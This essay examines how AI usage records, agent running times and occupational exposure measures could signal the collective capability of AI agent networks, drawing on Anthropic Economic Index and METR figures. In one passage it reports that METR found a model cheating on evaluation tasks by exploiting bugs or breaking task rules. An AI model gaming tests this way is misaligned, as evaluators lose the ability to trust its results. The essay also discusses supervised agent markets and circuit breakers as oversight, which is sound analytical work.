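# Economic and usage indicators as early signals of the collective capability of AI systems

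## Why look for AI capability in the economy as well as in tests?

Economic and usage indicators are regularly measured quantities from which we can infer what AI systems are able to do. Examples are the number of tasks that people hand over to AI systems, the money that passes between software agents, and a country's output per hour worked. Researchers normally measure AI capability with tests, by giving a system a set of problems and counting how many it solves. Indicators instead track effects that AI systems have already had on the world. Their main attraction is that they might detect capabilities that a group of systems has but none of its members has alone, which tests measure badly.

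An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. Agents that exchange messages, tasks or payments form an agent network, even if they have different owners. The network's collective capability is everything it can do as a whole, including tasks that no member can do alone. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner although no single employee can, and someone who interviewed the employees one at a time would have trouble guessing that the company can.

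### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They observe that most safety work assumes a single system, built by a single developer who can test it before release. They propose that AGI might instead appear first as a patchwork of many agents with complementary skills. None of the agents would be general, but by passing work to one another, the group could do what a general intelligence could do.

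Their example is a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the assignment. Agent B uses a search tool to fetch market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue, net income and similar figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from those figures and the market news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together, the four agents produce a report that none of them could produce alone. The example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence, since a single current agent with a search tool, a document reader and a code interpreter could probably write such a report by itself.

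Complementary skills come partly from scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and sub-agents. Developers tune a scaffold to one field, which may make the agent less competent in others, so agents gradually become specialists. These specialists then need a way to find and call each other. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of shared standards for this, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, may matter as much as any improvement in the agents themselves.

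The hypothesis would be wrong if a single model became general before any network did. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models struggled with software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Models have improved a great deal since, but the argument from cost still holds at least in part. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses pick something cheaper that is good enough. Even if the best models became cheap, a specialised one might still be cheaper. It is an open question how much of the economy's work would then go through networks rather than one very good model.

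A patchwork of agents may have no clear moment of arrival, unlike a single general system, which its developer can test and date. Skills might accumulate slowly as agents join. Or capability might jump when somebody introduces an orchestrator that divides tasks more sensibly and picks better agents for each piece, even if the agents themselves haven't changed. Tomašev and colleagues also consider networks with no orchestrator, in which agents buy skills from one another. Under a weaker definition, they include networks that hire people for narrow or physical jobs, as long as the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating.

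So they propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by what it does. A network qualifies if it routinely solves tasks that no member can routinely solve alone, and if those tasks span enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. They don't specify how many domains are enough. These tasks are also hard to identify, because one has to know how each member would have done alone on the tasks that the network completed.

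They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that coalitions of agents complete, the rate at which new collaborations produce new abilities, and consolidation in the graph of which agents interact with each other. A stable cluster with heavy interaction inside it could be the beginning of what they call an "intelligence core". Because the change may be continuous, they would watch growth rates as well as thresholds.

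All of this assumes that the observer can see inside the network. Tomašev and colleagues envision a supervised market in which every agent has a registered identity and a log of its dealings, and automatic circuit breakers stop runaway activity. Agents on the open internet have no such supervisor. An outside observer can only test individual agents and study the traces that the network leaves in usage records, payments and output.

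### Where tests fall short

The time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrates what a careful test can and cannot measure. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run.

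Most tests before release evaluate one model in one scaffold. For example, METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran it on five tasks. A scaffold may contain sub-agents, so such a test can detect some teamwork among copies of one model, but it can't show what the model will later do together with other companies' agents.

Testers can examine teams instead of individual agents, and that is the right way to assess a particular team, but somebody has to choose the team. Twenty different agents can form 1,048,555 different groups of two or more, without counting the different ways to arrange which agents give orders to which. On the open internet, agents form combinations that no tester thought of, and they do so after the tests are over.

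Tests also stop measuring capability well once a model solves nearly every task, because too few tasks remain to show where it would start to fail. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its chart of time horizons that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, because most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*). METR (2026) also found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or breaking the task's rules. It detected more such runs than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold.

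METR has since extended the range. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as growing fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older suite, but the new suite will probably saturate too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, states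 that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

Tests can overstate AI capability as well as understate it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares projections from test scores with records that OpenAI and Google published of AI use inside their own companies. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the systems handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which makes the test-based projections 41 and 33 times too long. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's staff know their own code and work faster. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which still leaves a good part of the gap. Tests also favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while most paid work is messier.

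Indirect evidence still has serious limits. Sarma and colleagues think that outsiders who try to infer from indirect signals how far AI has automated AI research would do far worse than the laboratories' own monitoring. They also advise tying safety measures to capability itself, since a dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it. Language models largely drafted their text, and human researchers checked it. At best, economic indicators can supplement tests by covering what the tests do not measure.

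### From capability to statistic

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people tend to conflate: a capability exists somewhere, products and workflows incorporate it, and it has measurable effects on society. Dividing the process into smaller steps makes indicators easier to interpret. A capability goes into a product, people or firms adopt the product, adoption leads to activity, some of the activity results in finished output, and some of that output appears in official figures. An indicator measured at any step is delayed by all the steps before it.

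A developer may hold a capable model back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons, in which case the capability does not become a product. With networks of AI systems, the order can reverse. The products are released first, and the collective capability appears later, when somebody connects them. A record of new releases would not show this when it happened.

Technologies are adopted at very different speeds. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, according to historical research that Sarma and colleagues cite. They warn against assuming that AI will repeat these delays, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once. For agents, Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace to depend on the cost of putting them to work. A high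 cost would keep the network of agents sparse, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, the network may become dense faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

Adoption figures can misstate activity, mostly because of what they count. A firm can buy a thousand licences that nobody uses, and a single employee can start an agent that makes ten thousand calls overnight. Activity, meanwhile, may not produce finished work. An agent may draft the same report five times and a person may still have to write the final version. If people have to check everything that agents produce, the amount of finished work depends on how fast people can read.

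The last step, into official figures, loses more information than one might expect. Statistical offices record what things sell for. If agents make translation nearly free, spending on translation may fall while the amount of translated text rises, and statisticians can see the increase only if they separate price from quantity. A company doesn't sell the analysis it writes for its own managers, so that work reaches the national accounts only through what the company does sell. Survey offices also publish on a fixed schedule and revise their first estimates.

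Measured productivity can also fall while AI capability is rising. Tomašev and colleagues refer to the productivity J-curve, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A new general-purpose technology brings benefits only after firms have reorganised around it by redesigning jobs, retraining people and cleaning up their data. This takes working time now, and the accounts mostly leave out the asset it creates.

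Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to rebuild its procedures around AI agents. Output falls to 90 units while the firm still employs 100 people, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 are back at their normal work, each produces 1.25 units, and measured productivity rises by 39% from its low point. On a chart, the dip and the larger rise after it look like a J. Measured productivity is misleading in both years. In the first, it leaves out the valuable work the ten people did on the new procedures, and in the second, part of the gain is the return on that uncounted investment.

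This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer AI capability from productivity statistics. One would expect flat or falling productivity if agents were useless and firms were wasting their time on them, but also if firms were busy integrating agents into everything they do.

### Timeliness, noise and coverage

An indicator's usefulness as a signal depends on three properties. The first is timeliness, which is how soon after a change in capability the indicator moves and the new figure is published. The publication delay alone can be long. If an office publishes a quarterly figure six weeks after the quarter ends, the events it covers are already six to nineteen weeks old.

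Noise is movement in an indicator caused by something other than capability, such as sampling, product changes, seasons or manipulation. In January 2026, a social network called Moltbook drew great attention when more than a million AI agents seemed to be talking to each other. Sarma and colleagues recount that security researchers then found that people had directed most of the activity. The number of accounts was therefore a very poor measure of what agents can do together.

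Coverage is the share of relevant AI activity that an indicator captures. One AI company's usage records leave out conversations with its competitors' models and all use of freely downloadable models on people's own machines. When agents work across several companies' systems, each company's records capture only part of their activity.

Economic and usage indicators can mislead in both directions. Use can grow without any new capability, for instance when a company halves its price or switches an agent on by default in its office software. Capability can also grow without any use the public could observe. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI) that the data included three internal models stronger than any the public had seen. No public usage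 record would have contained those models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Direct inspection also had limits, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In networks, the two errors can occur together. A poor orchestrator that sends every piece of work back three times generates a lot of messages and payments. If a good one replaces it, the network can do harder tasks with less traffic.

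## What do AI companies' usage records measure?

Usage records can be among the earliest signs of a new capability, because companies log requests as users make them. They also contain details that are hard to collect through an outside survey, such as how often users had to step in. But only the companies hold these records, so everyone else depends on what they choose to publish.

The most useful series for following change is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic describes what people do with its Claude models. It covers the chat product Claude.ai, where people type requests and read the answers, and the application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. API customers are mostly businesses. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, also accounts for a large share of the API records.

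### How Anthropic builds the index

For its January report *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million chat conversations and one million API records from a single week in November 2025. The chat sample came from the free plan and the two paid plans for individuals. The API sample included only traffic that customers sent directly to Anthropic, so it excluded use of Claude through other companies' cloud services.

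A Claude model then answers a fixed list of questions about each transcript, so no employee has to read it. One of its jobs is to match the conversation to a similar task in O*NET, the US government's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. More than 3,000 of these tasks appeared in the November chats. The most common, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of chats and about a tenth of API records.

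Finally, Anthropic adds up the answers and publishes the totals. To protect privacy, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) leaves out any country, or any combination of country and task, without at least 15 conversations and five accounts. For clusters of similar requests, the minimum is 500 conversations from 250 accounts.

These rules protect users, but they also hide rare activity, which is where a new collective capability would probably begin. If one firm ran a remarkable agent network from a dozen accounts, its work would not form a published cluster of its own. Appel and colleagues also excluded conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations, so the data omit some of the most worrying uses.

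A small group can still distort the totals. In August 2025, Utah had 3.78 times as much Claude use as its working-age population would predict, almost the highest figure in the United States. Appel and colleagues found that a notable part of this use might come from coordinated abuse. Utah's conversations also showed far more delegation than average. Reading Utah's figures as a sign of unusually capable AI would have been a serious mistake, although the researchers' checks suggested that the abuse did not drive the wider results.

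### Claude's estimates of its own work

The January 2026 report added five measures that Anthropic calls primitives:

- **Task complexity:** how long the task would take a person alone, how long it takes with AI, and whether the conversation contains several tasks.
- **Skills:** how many years of education a reader would need to understand the prompt and the answer, and whether the user could have done the task without Claude.
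- **Use case:** work, coursework or personal.
- **Autonomy:** how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **Success:** whether Claude completed the task.

Claude produces all of these estimates, including the one for success. In November 2025, it rated its own work successful in 67% of chats and 49% of API records. Its success rate fell as tasks got longer, as it does in tests of AI agents.

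Anthropic checked the measures by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats, which staff could read because the users had sent feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. It kept nine classifiers, which are models that assign each transcript to a category, and claims only that they are directionally accurate. When Claude rated success, its answers to a simple question agreed with the human ratings better than its answers to an elaborate one.

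I would put less weight on the success figures than on most of the others. Claude judges success from the transcript alone, which doesn't show whether the client accepted the document or the program crashed the next day. Each API record is also only a single request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so an unfinished step may look like a failure. Anthropic suggests that the gap between the chat and API figures may also exist because chat users can clarify and correct until they get what they wanted. In that case, the 67% success rate for chat partly reflects the users' own work.

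### Did people delegate more as models improved?

Since its first report in February 2025, Anthropic has sorted conversations into five types of interaction. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user delegates a task and then sends corrections. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user learns about something, works through a task with Claude, or asks it to check existing work. The automation share is the percentage of conversations that count as automation.

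The published figures provide little evidence that this share rises with capability, although it seems reasonable to expect it to, since people hand over more to a system that makes fewer mistakes.

| When people used Claude | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 41% | 56% | not covered |
| February to March 2025 | below augmentation | above automation | not covered |
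| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | sharp fall, size not stated |
| Spring 2026 | no overall share stated | no overall share stated | no overall share stated |

The first row follows Anthropic's later account. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues gave 43% automation and 57% augmentation in the original report. Leaving out the few conversations that fit neither group would explain most of the difference. The 44% for February 2026 comes from a summary, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). The last row refers to the June 2026 report. In mid-November, Anthropic still dated the index's last update to 26 June.

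Automation's share of chats rose by about three percentage points overall in a little over a year. It peaked partway through, in August 2025, when automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues considered whether the models had become better at getting things right on the first attempt or users had learned to trust them. They also mentioned a change in who was using Claude. The increase appeared across many occupations, so it did not come only from a shift towards tasks that are easy to delegate.

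However, part of the increase came from Anthropic switching its classifier from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues reclassified the August conversations with the older model, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. This was still an increase, but automation probably would not have overtaken augmentation, which would have been around 50%.

In November, the share fell back to 45%. Anthropic points to new features that may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude, such as file creation and memory across conversations. It had also changed the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the effect of such changes as modest, but the share fell by four points, the same as the difference between the two classifiers in August. Without a rerun of the November data, it's hard to say how much of the reversal came from a change in how people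 used Claude.

The next interval offers a rough test of the link with capability. The November sample came just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and the February sample coincided with the release of Opus 4.6. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that augmentation in chat nevertheless increased slightly. The prompts also became a little simpler. The education needed to understand them fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the estimated time a person would need for the task fell by about two minutes. The models had improved, but many casual users had joined, asking about sport and the weather.

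Coding work was also moving from chat to Claude Code, which can lower the automated share of chats even if delegation is growing overall. If 45 of 100 chats are automated and ten of those move to Claude Code, 35 of the remaining 90 are automated. The share falls from 45% to 39%, even though people are delegating just as much.

The API share fell sharply in February 2026, even though the delegated coding had moved to the API. The main text of Anthropic's report doesn't explain why. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows were classified, and two details in Anthropic's report make that plausible.

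Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, which the index treats as separate tasks. Someone may delegate an entire programming job in one sentence, but the sample might include only a call from the middle of the job, in which Claude reads an error message and changes a line. A classifier that sees only this call can't tell that a person delegated the whole job.

Second, augmentation in the API rose only slightly. If automation fell sharply at the same time, most of the lost share must have gone to records that fit neither group. If people had taken back control of their work, augmentation would have risen more. Fragments seem a likelier cause of the increase in unclassifiable records. This is an inference from two short descriptions, but I think it is the best available explanation. If it is right, a more capable agent can lower measured automation because it takes more steps by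 itself.

Experienced users seem to get more out of the models while delegating less, which is another reason to doubt that delegation tracks capability. People who had signed up at least six months earlier worked with Claude more iteratively and were 8.7 percentage points less likely to simply give it an instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic had guessed that they would automate more. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after Anthropic accounted for the task, the model and the country. However, Claude judged the conversations here too, and people who got poor results may have left before the six months were up.

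### Weekends, tax deadlines and school holidays

Until 2026, each report described one week of use. For the June report, Anthropic sampled conversations every day, which makes it possible to see how much the figures change while the models stay the same.

About 35% of weekday conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, were personal, compared with just under 50% at weekends. Business letters and slide decks made up a smaller share of weekend conversations, while medical questions and emotional support made up a larger one. Tax questions varied even more. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, they were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They were about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

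Such swings can carry over into the automation share. If users delegated in 50% of work conversations and 35% of personal ones, the overall share would be about 45% with the weekday mix and about 42.5% with the weekend mix. This difference of about 2.5 percentage points is larger than the whole change in chat's automation share between November 2025 and February 2026, even though users in the example delegate at the same rates throughout the week.

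A sample that covers a full week averages out differences between weekdays and weekends, but not between seasons. Coursework fell from 19% of chats in November to 12% in February, partly because many students were on winter break. *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* found that the share fell 12 points in countries where most students were on holiday and five points where classes were in session. It also notes that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had just brought in new users. An analyst could remove the weekly pattern with a few months of daily data, but removing the yearly one would take several years of data, during which the products and users would keep changing.

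### Autonomy is partly a property of the product

The autonomy score might seem closer to capability than the automation share, because it rates how much Claude decides, not only how much the user intervenes. A request to translate a paragraph into French is fully automated but needs little autonomy, since the original text largely determines the translation. Building a website needs more autonomy because it leaves hundreds of choices open.

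A higher automation share doesn't always come with greater autonomy. In November 2025, API customers automated far more than chat users did, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Between November and February, autonomy in chat rose while the automation share slipped, so the two may not measure the same thing.

In June 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork, sorting conversations by what they produced, such as a script, a presentation or a blog post. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About a third of that difference came from Claude Code users producing different things, and the rest came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they did the same tasks.

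The difference is clearest for blog posts. Requests were similar in Claude Code and in chat or Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

The product seems to matter more than the model in explaining Claude Code's higher scores. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, more often (54% against 10%), which could in principle account for the difference. But Anthropic found that among sessions that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

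A rise in the average autonomy score is weak evidence that models have improved, because the score would also rise if people moved from chat to Claude Code and kept using the same model. That shift would still matter. Claude Code is a scaffold that can access files and run programs, so the whole system can do things that the model can't do in a chat window. Such effects are worth detecting in studies of networks, where much of the capability may come from how the parts are connected.

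People choose which product to open, which makes usage hard to compare across products. Someone who starts Claude Code may already intend to hand over the job, and the tasks also differ, since writing a blog post hardly requires running a program. To separate the product's effect from these differences, Anthropic would have to compare the same people doing the same tasks in both products. It would also have to check the quality of the work, because high autonomy with poor results would suggest that users trusted the product too much.

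The June report also included a survey of Claude users, in which people who delegated more believed AI could do more of their work. Anthropic notes that people may learn what Claude can do by delegating, or may delegate because they already believed it was capable.

### How long agents work without interruption

Running time is another possible measure of delegation. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic examined how long Claude Code works before it stops or a person interrupts it. The typical stretch lasted around 45 seconds. The longest stretches, roughly one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

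The increase was smooth across model releases. If rising capability were the only cause, one would expect a jump at each release, so growing trust, more ambitious requests and changes to the product probably all contributed. The study covered Anthropic's own coding agent in detail but not agents that other companies build on Claude, because Anthropic can't reliably join their separate API requests into sessions. It included no data on agents that run on competitors' models.

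Duration is also a weak measure because a slow agent runs longer than a fast one on the same job. It also depends heavily on what counts as running. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents directed interactively by the company's staff were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. Those agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If waiting counts, an hour of agent time may therefore contain only about 12 minutes of work.

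Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Where attention is the bottleneck, agent hours depend on how much people can supervise, and a better model might not increase them much. Anthropic's staff are also very unrepresentative of AI users, so the six-to-one ratio is at most a hint of what other companies may see later.

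### ChatGPT and OpenRouter

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is OpenAI's best-known usage study. The researchers also used a model to classify messages without reading the messages themselves, but their categories were different. About half of the messages asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something. Requests for information or advice grew faster than requests to produce something over the year they studied, even though the models were improving. Anthropic's chat figures are similar, so the flat automation share is less likely to be specific to Claude or its classifiers.

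ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so the study describes ordinary use better. However, it covers only adults on consumer plans who haven't opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. It leaves out business subscriptions and the API, which carry much of the work that companies hand to agents. Its categories also differ from Anthropic's, so one can't add the two companies' figures together. For example, the study counts a request for a draft as "doing" whether the user accepts the first version or rewrites it over ten rounds.

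OpenRouter lets developers switch between many companies' models through a single account, and it publishes how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) each model handles on its service. Its data can show customers moving from one company to another within days, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see in its own records. But the data leave out companies that buy directly from a model's maker, people who use chat products, and anyone running a model on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually price-sensitive, since easy switching is a large part of what it sells.

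Token counts are a poor measure of capability. In Anthropic's June data, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, while conversations about building apps used more than three times as many. More valuable work tended to use more tokens, but with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. Token counts also rise when a model reasons longer before answering or an agent gets stuck in a loop, and fall when models become more efficient.

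The unit of observation in all these records also suits one user working with one AI system. When agents from different companies work together, each company logs only its own part. OpenRouter might carry all the requests, but a token count would not show that one led to another. Even within a single company, the five interaction types are designed for a person who gives directions or learns something, and none covers an agent that takes its instructions from another agent. Anthropic expects exchanges between AI systems to become more common, perhaps in forms that simple classifiers can't interpret.

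## How much of each occupation's work do AI systems do?

Usage records show what people ask AI systems to do, but not what share of a job those requests make up. A million requests to repair spreadsheet formulas could be most of the work in one occupation or a trivial part of the work in fifty. To estimate that share, researchers match AI use to the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation, then calculate a percentage for the whole occupation.

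Several such percentages are in use. They are easy to confuse because they all sound like "the share of the job that AI can do", but one may be twice as large as another for the same job.

### Four measures and their formulas

The sums below run over all of an occupation's tasks. A task's time share is the fraction of working time it takes up.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Theoretical exposure | sum of (time share × feasibility score) |
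| Observed exposure | sum of (time share × usage weight) |
| Effective coverage | sum of (time share × success rate) |
| Reported exposure | average of workers' own estimates |

The feasibility score comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A theoretical exposure of 100% therefore means that a model could speed up every task in the job, which is a much weaker claim than saying it could do the job without a person.

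Anthropic introduced observed exposure in a study of AI's effects on the labour market. The measure accounts for the working time spent on each task and how people use Claude for it. A task's usage weight is 0 unless the task counts as feasible on the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. For tasks that meet both conditions, fully automated use gets a weight of 1 and augmentative use 0.5. Task coverage is a simpler measure that ignores working time and type of use. It is the share of an occupation's listed tasks that appear in the usage data.

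Anthropic introduced effective coverage in its January 2026 report, defining it as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. Claude itself estimated the success rate from chat conversations. A task's share of the day reflects how long it takes and how often workers told O*NET they do it.

Reported exposure comes from survey answers and needs no usage data. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today. They chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and the researchers used the midpoint of each band. Anticipated exposure comes from asking the same question about 12 months from now.

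### One invented job, five answers

Suppose a museum employs assistants to manage loans of artworks. The job has five tasks:

| Task | Time share | Feasibility score | Use of Claude | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to lenders | 20% | 1 | augmentative | 90% |
| Updating loan records | 30% | 1 | augmentative | 60% |
| Researching objects | 10% | 1 | automated | 90% |
| Checking insurance terms | 20% | 0.5 | none seen | none |
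| Packing objects | 20% | 0 | none seen | none |

Theoretical exposure is 20 + 30 + 10 + 10 = 70%. Task coverage is 60%, since three of the five tasks appear in the usage data. Observed exposure is 10 + 15 + 10 = 35%, because the two largest of those three count at half weight. Effective coverage is 18 + 18 + 9 = 45%. If the assistants all choose the 40% to 60% band when asked, reported exposure is 50%.

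The measures also respond to different events. If a better model raises the success rate for loan records from 60% to 90%, effective coverage rises to 54%, while theoretical exposure, task coverage and observed exposure do not change. If the assistants stop revising letters with Claude and have it write them on its own, observed exposure rises to 45%, although the model is the same. If they begin asking Claude about insurance terms, task coverage rises to 80%, even if the answers are useless.

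Effective coverage is in principle the best of these measures for detecting new capability, because it is the only one that uses a success rate. But it relies on Claude to judge its own work, so it has all the weaknesses of that method.

### What the usage data show

The measures diverge in practice for data entry keyers. People had used Claude for only two of the nine tasks that O*NET lists for the occupation, so its task coverage was 22%. But one of those tasks, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of the working day, and Claude's success rate on it was high. Anthropic therefore found that the occupation had one of the highest effective coverages. In the labour market study, Anthropic put the occupation's observed exposure at 67%.

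Radiologists also rank higher on effective coverage than on task coverage, because Claude rated itself highly on their two biggest tasks, interpreting images and preparing reports. Microbiologists rank lower on effective coverage because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time. The radiologists' result is doubtful because Anthropic matches conversations to tasks, not to the user's occupation, so a patient who asks Claude to explain a scan could add to radiologists' coverage. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about teachers, since a conversation that matches the task of giving a lecture may not reduce the time a teacher spends lecturing.

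The share of occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks rose from 36% in Anthropic's earlier work to 49% by January 2026. But Anthropic got the later figure by combining its reports, so a task that has appeared once presumably stays in the count. Such a total tends to rise as more people try more things, even if the models don't improve.

Sample size has a similar effect. Anthropic's privacy minimum of 15 conversations per task is 0.015% of a sample of 100,000 but only 0.0015% of a sample of a million, so a bigger sample brings in many rare tasks. When Anthropic moved its estimate of AI's effect on US productivity growth to the bigger sample, counting every task above the minimum would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 percentage points a year, even though the AI systems hadn't changed. Anthropic avoided the jump by choosing a higher threshold so that the new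 sample would reproduce the old result.

Success rates have a different problem because users choose which tasks to give the AI. In the API records from November 2025, Claude's success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, extending the trend line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. In METR's tests, the comparable figure was about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period. The chat figure is probably so high in large part because users corrected Claude's work and avoided tasks they expected to fail. Anthropic points out that a better model might not improve these figures, because people may respond by giving it harder versions of the same tasks. Effective coverage could then stay flat while capability rises.

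### The gap between theoretical and observed exposure

In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%, according to Anthropic's labour market study. Among individual occupations, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no observed exposure because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

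Some of the gap is capability that people aren't yet using. Authorising drug refills has the top score in the 2023 ratings, for example, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can hold back use. The formula also accounts for part of the gap. If people used Claude for every computing task but always worked through the task with it, observed exposure could not exceed 50%.

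The 2023 ratings cause a more serious problem for anyone watching for unexpected abilities. They describe what language models could do in early 2023, and Anthropic counts a task only if raters judged it feasible then. If people began giving AI systems a task that the raters had scored 0, observed exposure would not change. Such tasks made up only 3% of Claude use across the first four index reports, so excluding them hardly affects the totals. But unexpected abilities are most likely to appear in these tasks, so the measure is likely to miss them.

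Anthropic checked its measure of observed exposure against employment projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, projected employment growth to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower, while theoretical exposure shows no such relationship. This is weak support because the projections are forecasts, and Anthropic notes in the same study that earlier ones added little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends.

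### What workers think AI could do

The June survey included about 9,700 Claude users, and Anthropic linked their answers to samples of their conversations. Across occupations, reported exposure rose with both observed and theoretical exposure. It was consistently higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical.

That order makes sense because the measures are based on different questions. Workers judged what AI could do, whereas observed exposure covers only what people already do with Claude. Workers were also thinking of their own jobs, and few people do every task that O*NET lists for their occupation. However, if a worker believes that AI could speed up a task but not do it alone, that task adds only to theoretical exposure.

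Close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the next year than for the present, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The expected increase was about the same in every occupation, even though AI already does far more of a software engineer's work than a construction manager's. The answers therefore seem to reflect a general belief about AI more than knowledge of particular jobs. If Anthropic repeats the survey in 2027, it can compare these expectations with what people then report.

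The sample differs greatly from the American workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Women made up 12% of respondents. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period, which removed the people most likely to have found AI unhelpful.

A change in who answers the survey could also move the average. People with at least 15 years of experience put AI's share of their work about ten points lower than people in their first year did. Experienced workers may know better which parts of the job require judgment, or beginners may get the tasks that are easiest to automate. Either way, if Claude attracted less experienced users, reported exposure would rise even if AI had not improved.

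### Adoption and capability in nine occupations

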